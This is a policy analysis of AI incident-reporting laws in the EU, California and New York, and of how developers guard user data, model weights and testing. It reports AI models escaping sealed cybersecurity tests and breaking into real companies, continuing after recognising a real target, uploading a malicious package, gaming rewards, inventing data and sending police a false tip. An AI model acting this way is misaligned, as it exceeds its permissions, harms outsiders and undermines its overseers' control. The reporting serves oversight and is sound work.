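AI developers have long had to report losses of personal data because breach notification laws apply to them. Until 2025, hardly any law required them to report harms specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights, the discovery of a dangerous capability, or an attack that a model carries out without instructions. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can handle many kinds of tasks), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

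Newer laws have narrowed this gap. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. How much these laws change depends on which incidents they require developers to report. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model today and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably have to tell a European regulator within five days, but SB 53 would not require it to tell California.

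### The rules in December 2026

The table shows the main rules for five kinds of harm. The EU rows combine the AI Act with its voluntary code of practice, which sets the deadlines.

| Harm | Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Audience | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of personal data | GDPR | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | €10 million or 2% of global turnover |
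| Loss of personal data | California's breach law | An intruder acquires listed types of data in usable form | 30 days | Residents affected, and the Attorney General if there are more than 500 | $2,500 per violation |
| Theft of model weights | SEC cyber incident rule | The theft is material to investors in a listed company | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public | No single cap |
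| Theft of model weights | EU AI Act and code | A serious security breach, with or without injury | 5 days | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
| Theft of model weights | SB 53 | The theft leads to death or bodily injury | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | EU AI Act and code | No incident report; the developer describes test results in a report on the model | When the model goes on the market | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | €15 million or 3% |
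| Dangerous capability found in testing | SB 53 | No incident report; the developer publishes its risk assessment | When it releases the model | The public | $1 million per violation |
| Harmful action by a model | EU AI Act and code | A serious cyberattack, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for an attack, 15 for the rest | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Harmful action by a model | SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or certain kinds of deception | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
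| Severe outcome | EU AI Act and code | A death, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death, 2 for disruption | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Severe outcome | SB 53 | A catastrophe with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |

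(The percentages apply when they come to more than the fixed sums.)

New York will use California's triggers but give firms only 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Its fines will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

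SB 53 covers *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not cover models below that threshold, however capable they are. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's duty to report serious incidents has a lower presumed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

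### Personal data

The GDPR gives a firm 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report only if the risk to people is high. European firms would then have to report fewer data losses, so they would have less reason to prioritise preventing them.

American breach laws require AI developers to report fewer losses of user data than European law does. California's law, which grew out of the 2002 act, covers only listed types of data. A developer that leaks an archive of chatbot conversations must report it if the archive includes usernames with their passwords, or names with social security numbers, but not merely because the conversations are private. In Europe, almost any conversation that points to an identifiable person would be covered.

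Stolen weights might count as personal data in Europe. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people can sometimes extract that data from it. Anyone who stole a model that isn't anonymous would also have stolen personal data, and the 72-hour rule could apply. A developer could argue that extraction is too unlikely to matter, and each model would need its own analysis.

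Breach laws also put the duty to notify people on the organisation that held the data. When OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, any duty to notify anyone whose personal data was stolen would have fallen on Hugging Face. So a developer's model can cause a reportable harm that the developer does not have to report under those laws.

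### Model weights

The oldest rule that can apply to the theft of model weights comes from securities law. Since December 2023, companies that file regular reports with the SEC have had to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for events between those reports. An incident is any unauthorised event that endangers a company's computer systems or the information on them. The information need not be personal, so the rule covers trade secrets and model weights as well as customer records. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

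Large listed companies that develop AI, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, already have this duty, but private companies do not. Anthropic made a securities filing in October 2026, but for a company offering shares to the public, the duty starts only when its registration takes effect.

Materiality would probably work differently for the two kinds of company. If thieves copied a model that cost $2 billion to develop, a company worth $3 trillion with a dozen other businesses could reasonably decide that the theft would matter little to its investors. A company that sells little except access to its models would find that hard to argue. Harm that the thieves might do to other people counts only to the extent that it affects the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. The four-day deadline starts when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do without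 unreasonable delay. The company can wait longer if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and the theft of a powerful model is an obvious candidate for this exception.

SB 53 explicitly covers model weights but sets a much higher threshold for reporting. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, is a *critical safety incident* only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The developer then has 15 days from discovery to report it, according to *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

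This trigger will seldom work as a warning. Suppose thieves copy a model in January, and in June someone uses the copy to attack a hospital, where a patient dies. The developer has nothing to report in January. In June it must report only if it discovers that the attackers used its model and that the theft led to the death, and it will have no logs to check if they ran the model on their own computers. The category for catastrophes doesn't help either, because its definition of property damage excludes lost equity value, so a theft that cut the developer's market value by $10 billion would not count as $1 billion of damage.

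SB 53 requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. A developer whose weights are stolen because it ignored its published precautions has therefore broken the law, but it has to tell the state about the theft only if someone gets hurt.

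New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them and their accidental release, even if nobody was injured, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's. The amending law, signed on 27 March 2026 according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), did so, but New York's rule is still stricter than California's in one respect. As Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes it, a developer must report when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, as well as when it knows.

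The strictest rule on model weights is in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which tells developers how to meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. Signatories commit to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these requirements, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches include the *exfiltration* of weights, which the Code defines as an unauthorised person or the model itself accessing or transferring them. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if no one is hurt.

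The Code leaves some doubt about whether the deadline covers ordinary theft of a model. The deadline applies when the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, and a model that a thief copies is the thing stolen rather than a participant in the theft. But the definition of exfiltration mentions unauthorised actors separately from the model, which would make little sense if ordinary theft did not count.

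The Code of Practice covers theft of model weights, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta declined to in 2025. The AI Act itself defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Weight theft is not on that list, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it need not report a theft that has not yet harmed anyone.

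### Dangerous capabilities found in testing

None of these laws treats the discovery of a dangerous capability as an incident. If a developer finds in testing that its new model can plan a serious cyberattack, it faces no incident-reporting deadline, but it must describe the finding in documents it produces for other reasons.

In California the main document is the transparency report that developers must publish when they release a new frontier model. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), another law firm's summary, the report must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and outsiders' role in them. The developer may include this in a *system card*, the long description that companies already publish with their models. Because the report is due at release, a capability in a model that the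 developer keeps for itself may never appear in one.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, as CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports. If a developer finds the cyberattack capability in March, uses the model internally until September and then releases it, the state may receive a confidential summary by June, while the public first reads about the capability in September.

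A developer must summarise any assessments it makes, but it largely decides how thorough they are. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. Breach laws create the same incentive when they depend on what a firm knows. California limits this incentive somewhat by holding developers to their published frameworks, which must explain how they assess such risks, and by penalising false statements about them.

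The European arrangement is similar but gives the regulator more information. Developers that sign the Code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They also keep detailed records of their tests and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and hand them over on request. They publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

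Firms therefore describe dangerous capabilities but do not report them. It is uncertain whether describing a capability is as damaging to a developer as reporting it, but it may well be less so, because the developer can present the capability alongside the safeguards it has built and announce both on the day it launches a product.

### Harmful actions and severe outcomes

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of reporting triggers based on model behavior. Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. They include Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws, and all three define critical safety incidents using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to the catastrophe in the table, and the break-in injured nobody.

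The remaining category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider each condition. The models evaded restrictions and sought the answers to their own test, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to measure hacking ability on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the second condition was arguably met. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, because the event caused little financial damage and no injuries, far short of mass casualties.

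A developer often cannot tell whether these conditions hold until it has investigated, but the report is supposed to start an outside investigation. Arnold and Llerena add that even when the state laws apply, they require little more than a date and a brief summary.

The state triggers also cover some dangers better than others. A model that controls machinery could injure someone, and one injury is enough to require a report. A model that breaks into computers rarely injures anyone directly, so its developer may have nothing to report until the damage exceeds $1 billion. A model could do $20 million in damage to each of 40 companies without reaching that figure, even if all the attacks counted as one incident.

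Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable in Europe, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about an earlier episode in May, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online store of software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also mentions an unreported case in which OpenAI's models used a German-language website as a message board. It notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report, and that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

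A narrow reading may be right. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (the law firm act legal quotes the wording in full in its guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but neither of those episodes clearly fits the Act's four kinds of result. The Code's term "serious cybersecurity breach" is broader, but the Code does not define "serious".

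Near misses mostly stay private. Under the Code, developers report data on them only as background to a serious incident. If AI incidents were sorted into the oil industry's four tiers, the rules would require reports of the worst incidents and some lesser ones, but not of the frequent small failures that would show a trend.

### The planned EU investigations and the research exemption

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). A developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation.

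The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, in which models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office reportedly judged these documents insufficient and sent its own questions (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg).

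The reported complaint is that the companies may have failed to assess risks during internal research, not that they reported too late. The investigations therefore test how far the whole Act reaches. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews raised the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape a test environment.

The doubt comes from an exemption for research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore does not cover either incident, since both happened during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment of sale, which would mean that a model nobody can buy is not yet a product.

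The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk of losing control of a model, from the start of the model's large training run until its retirement. The Code likewise refers to a model's entire life. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs, though the strongest ones he lists apply to models already on the EU market.

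The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly, even when the model breaks into a real company. The agents in the Hugging Face case ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released, and the exemption would be easier to claim for the unreleased model.

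If the lawyers are right, a developer would have to report an attack by a model on sale but not the same attack by its next model during testing. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The rule would then leave out the stage when an accident might be worst, much as a quarter-end balance sheet leaves out the other days of the quarter. Developers would benefit without moving any risk, because the exemption already covers their work before a launch.

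### Federal law in the United States

The AI incident laws that Arnold and Llerena examined in July 2026 are all state laws. A federal act from 2022 directs the government's cybersecurity agency to require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it covers attacks on those operators, not the behaviour of AI models. The SEC's rule is the federal rule most likely to reveal the theft of model weights, and its purpose is to inform investors.

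In December 2025, the White House tried to limit the state laws with an executive order that threatened states with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband money, as IAPP reported when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Trump administration has also promoted a single federal AI law to replace the state laws.

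A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to accept compliance with federal laws or guidance as an alternative way to meet the state's duty to report incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers could then file one report instead of several. The federal trigger would determine which incidents they had to report, whether it was higher or lower than California's.

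### Who reads the reports

Reporting rules for personal data breaches and AI incidents differ in what they make public as well as in what triggers a report. A developer that loses personal data has to write to its customers, and in many states the Attorney General posts the details online. SB 53 exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, so those reports are confidential. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to report on the incidents to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027, with the cases combined and the names removed. Reports under the EU Code go to the AI Office, and the Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

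A confidential report should cost the firm less than a public one. In the two-asset example with a fixed budget of 6, a duty to report A that adds $80 million to the loss from a breach cuts spending on B from 3 to 2.2. If the firm must also report B, but confidentially and at a cost of only $10 million, spending on B rises only to 2.3. Making weights reportable on these terms would therefore do little to reverse any crowding out caused by public breach notices.

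The cost of a confidential report could also be much higher than $10 million. The AI Office can demand documents, open an investigation and restrict a model's sale across the EU, whereas Home Depot's customers hardly reacted to its breach. A company that earns much of its money from one or two models may fear the regulator more than the public. The mine safety evidence suggests the opposite. Mines improved once their citations had to appear in financial reports, even though inspectors already knew about every citation.

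Confidential incidents sometimes become public. Hugging Face announced its break-in five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, and independent security researchers made the RubyGems episode public. A developer has a much better chance of keeping a matter private when its own weights are copied, or its tests turn up a dangerous capability, than when its model attacks an outsider, who may disclose it.

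## How AI developers protect user data, model weights and dangerous capabilities

AI developers have been subject to breach notification laws for as long as they have had users, so researchers cannot compare their security before and after the laws. Developers also publish little about what they spend on security. The evidence, which consists of incidents, expert opinion and the companies' own accounts, shows more about what developers tell the public than about how they divide their spending.

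### Two incidents at OpenAI in 2023

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI made a change to a server that triggered a bug in the open-source software it used to store user information. Some ChatGPT users then saw the titles of other people's chats. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, for nine hours some paying subscribers could also have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card. The bug may have exposed the details of 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day, contacted the subscribers affected, and within the week published an apology, a technical explanation and a list of fixes.

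OpenAI handled the theft of its own secrets very differently. Early that year, a hacker broke into its messaging system and got into a forum where staff discussed the company's technology, but apparently took no training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Executives told the board, and told staff at a company meeting in April. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*. They didn't tell federal law enforcement because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The public found out from the New York Times 15 months after the staff meeting.

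Some employees thought the theft mattered more than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo about the incident and the company's weak protections, as Wodecki (2024) reports in *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken*. He worried that a state such as China could have got in the same way. OpenAI later dismissed him but said his security concerns were not the reason.

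The reason OpenAI executives reportedly gave for their silence is close to the test for when a breach notification law requires disclosure. This is a clear skew in disclosure but much weaker evidence of a skew in spending. Neither incident shows how much OpenAI spent on protecting user data or technical secrets, and its protection of both failed in 2023.

Breach laws may not explain why OpenAI disclosed the leak of user data but not the hack. California's law covers a card number only if the code needed to use it is also exposed, so it probably did not require OpenAI to notify subscribers that four digits of their card number and its expiry date had leaked. Users had also seen strangers' chat titles, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the leak quiet, while nobody outside the company could see the hack.

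The GDPR required OpenAI to report the breach to a regulator. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to notify it of the breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court. If the authority was right, OpenAI told the people who could see the problem but not the regulator. That fits the finding by Bisogni and colleagues that firms worry more about their reputation than about legal penalties.

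### How well developers guard model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, examines the theft of model weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates or its own disloyal staff, and one at level 5 could withstand a state that had made it a priority target.

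RAND concluded that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require companies to invest far more than they were on course to. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the security level each developer has reached is not public, and model weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops. Public ratings do not establish these security levels. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, relies on companies' published documents and survey answers.

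RAND's conclusion is evidence of under-protection, but that can occur without crowding out. In the two-asset example, a firm that would lose $400 million from a theft spends $9 million to prevent it. If the theft would cost society $10 billion in total, the best amount to spend is $49 million. A developer could therefore guard its weights carefully for commercial reasons and still spend less than a fifth of what would be best for society, even if no law had ever required it to report a loss of customer data. RAND's Sella Nevo similarly argues in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property but that market forces alone will not provide enough security.

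Basic controls, such as limits on who can log in, protect both weights and user data, but others protect only one. RAND points out that the weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Limiting the data leaving a developer's network to 10 megabits a second would protect the weights well but do almost nothing for user data. A thief would need more than 18 days to copy a two-terabyte model, but only about two hours to copy ten million customer records of one kilobyte each.

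At the highest security levels, the measures that protect user data and those that protect a developer's secrets have little in common. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the methods and know-how that make AI models better, the kind of material that the hacker found in OpenAI's forum. Some of it fits into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so computer security alone cannot protect it. This report also has five levels. The lower two mostly extend what companies already do, while the upper two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work and travel. A breach notification law gives a developer a reason to adopt the ordinary measures, which also help protect secrets, but hardly any reason to pay for the rest.

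Outside security checks also cover user data more than model weights. Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls over customer data. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such reports. No comparable audit of weight security is in wide use, and a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for RAND's top security level, appeared only in 2026. As with the encrypted laptops in Thaw's interviews, managers and customers can easily check one kind of protection and not the other. But customers are the main ones asking for SOC 2 reports, so breach laws are at most an indirect cause of this difference.

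Anthropic has published more than most developers about its commitments on weights. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 rules, which include measures to make the weights harder to steal. *Claude 4 You*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the announcement and explains that Anthropic acted because the model might soon need this protection, though it had not shown that the model already did. Under such a policy, a developer that finds a dangerous capability has to spend more on guarding weights. This directs money to preventing an unreportable harm, but it also gives the developer a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities.

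Known leaks are weak evidence of how well these protections work, because a spy who copied a model would keep it secret. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two were a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases, people with legitimate access passed the model on, and the leak became known because copies were online.

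More recent cases concern employees accused of taking technology. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing them of taking secrets about its chatbot Grok to a rival. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. The public heard about these cases because xAI and prosecutors chose to go to court. Companies can usually avoid explaining how their secrets got out.

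### A security drive at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a developer has moved staff between these risks. In early April 2026 the company began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security. Teams could return to their old work once they had met strict conditions, and most had done so by early summer.

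Many of the resulting measures protected both model weights and user data. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold either, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Like the login checks in the two-asset example, these controls are shared. The extra staff came from product development, so improving protection of user data did not have to weaken protection of the weights.

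Anthropic says it began its security drive because its model Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older controls could not handle. Breach laws do not seem to have prompted the drive.

During the same month, Anthropic was also spending heavily to prevent a harm that no law required it to report. In the stage of training called reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and earns rewards for success, and badly designed tasks can teach it to cheat. Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system behind them, and withdrew more than 10% of the tasks until it had fixed them. In February, it had discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed budget in which spending on user data protection crowds out everything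 else.

There were signs of a shortage, however. Before the freeze, Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automatic monitors. The company blames its rapid expansion and does not mention reporting duties.

Anthropic writes that the security drive overlooked tests of what its models can do, especially those run by outside firms. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

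User data and weights became safer together while the testing of dangerous capabilities fell behind, as the nursing home evidence suggested, but this pattern has a simpler explanation than disclosure rules. The tests ran on separate computers with no access to customer data or Anthropic's sensitive systems, so a security team looking for things a thief could take had no reason to start there. Anthropic later admitted that a test containing only fictional companies can look low-risk. The people at risk were outsiders, and a firm that mainly counts its own losses will tend to neglect them under any reporting rule.

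### Tests that reached real companies

The neglect became visible on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test computers were connected by mistake.

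Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations.

- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on even after its written reasoning had recognised that the company was real.
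- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further into its systems.
- In one run, a research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the system was real.

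The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents. Without the review, probably nobody would have reported them, because nobody knew they had happened.

Random sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a random 10% would have a 47% chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the full review missed. The company then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

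OpenAI's report led another developer to carry out the review, which found harms going back to January. In 2007, security chiefs told the Berkeley researchers that news of a personal data breach at one organisation had likewise led others to fix similar weaknesses. The effect was unusually strong here because several developers used the same supplier, Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report on weights. Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's models got out, and had similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

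More than one supplier had this problem. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 test runs and had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. The institute has since stopped doing so.

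Developers responded quickly once the incidents were public. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Before resuming them, it built a monitor that can block an attempted escape as it happens, and it asked outside testers to check that their test systems were sealed. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access to its records. Anthropic says its employees may share confidential information with METR. Breach notification laws do not cover the harm that all this spending addressed. Publicity, most of it voluntary, and pressure from the first disclosures seem to have prompted the spending.

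### How long developers took to tell the public

The table compares incidents with known dates. Developers that disclosed an incident themselves usually did so soon after discovering it, whether or not it involved their users' data.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found out | Public found out | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT exposes subscribers' data | 20 March 2023 | Same day | Same week | OpenAI |
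| Hacker reads OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | New York Times |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Wall Street Journal |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| A fourth case involving Claude | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic |
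| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic |

Google's silence is the best comparison with Anthropic's openness because the incidents were similar. Google's Gemini was also doing a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular, and its fictional target also shared a name with a real company. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public code repository in the other two. Irregular told the developers involved in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, when the Wall Street Journal reported them.

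After Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites, Google told the companies but not the public, because it did not regard the episode as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which draws on The Verge and the Journal. Google called it mistaken identity and said Gemini had stopped each time it found it was inside a real company. In July, Anthropic had also classed its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it published them anyway. Anthropic did have more to explain, since Opus 4.7 had not stopped. Where disclosure is voluntary, each developer decides which incidents to publish, and two companies with almost the same facts can reach opposite decisions.

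OpenAI has tried to specify what triggers disclosure. On 16 September it published six reports of unexpected behaviour and a framework for disclosing more. *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes an AI agent that needed an online source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user. In another case, a model in training instructed itself to invent missing data. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Gemini's break-ins would probably have counted as unauthorised actions.

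Among incidents in a developer's own daily work, the one that took longest to discover had trivial effects. An Anthropic system asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form saying that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them, and that they called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

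Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police, though its own report dates the notification a day later. By comparison, the companies that sent the 2014 breach letters studied by Bisogni and colleagues took an average of 58 days to discover a breach and another 44 to send the letter. Most breach laws set a deadline that runs from discovery. Such a deadline could have shortened only Anthropic's nine days.

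The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited software flaws to run commands on outside servers, and had got around tokens and fees that restricted access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and the White House. The company said that the incidents had minimal real-world impact and that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data. By contrast, OpenAI's executives reportedly chose not to disclose an incident in 2023 because no customer data was involved.

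Published incidents cannot show how common such events are, because a developer that searched less would find fewer and look better. Anthropic appears most often in the table partly because it searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found.

### Other reasons to protect what nobody has to report

A developer has a strong commercial reason to guard its weights. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights would avoid that cost and pay only to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). That incentive alone could explain why developers protect weights even though breach laws don't cover them, so weights are a poor case for detecting crowding out. Dangerous capabilities are a better case, because a developer loses nothing directly if its tests are too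 shallow to find one.

Developers test a great deal despite breach laws, though nobody can say how much more they would test without those laws. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and in July 2026 it had more than 141,000 runs to review for one type of problem alone. Its published safety policies depend on the results, and customers, governments and rival laboratories read those policies. Such policies give a developer some reason to test carefully, though it still chooses the tests.

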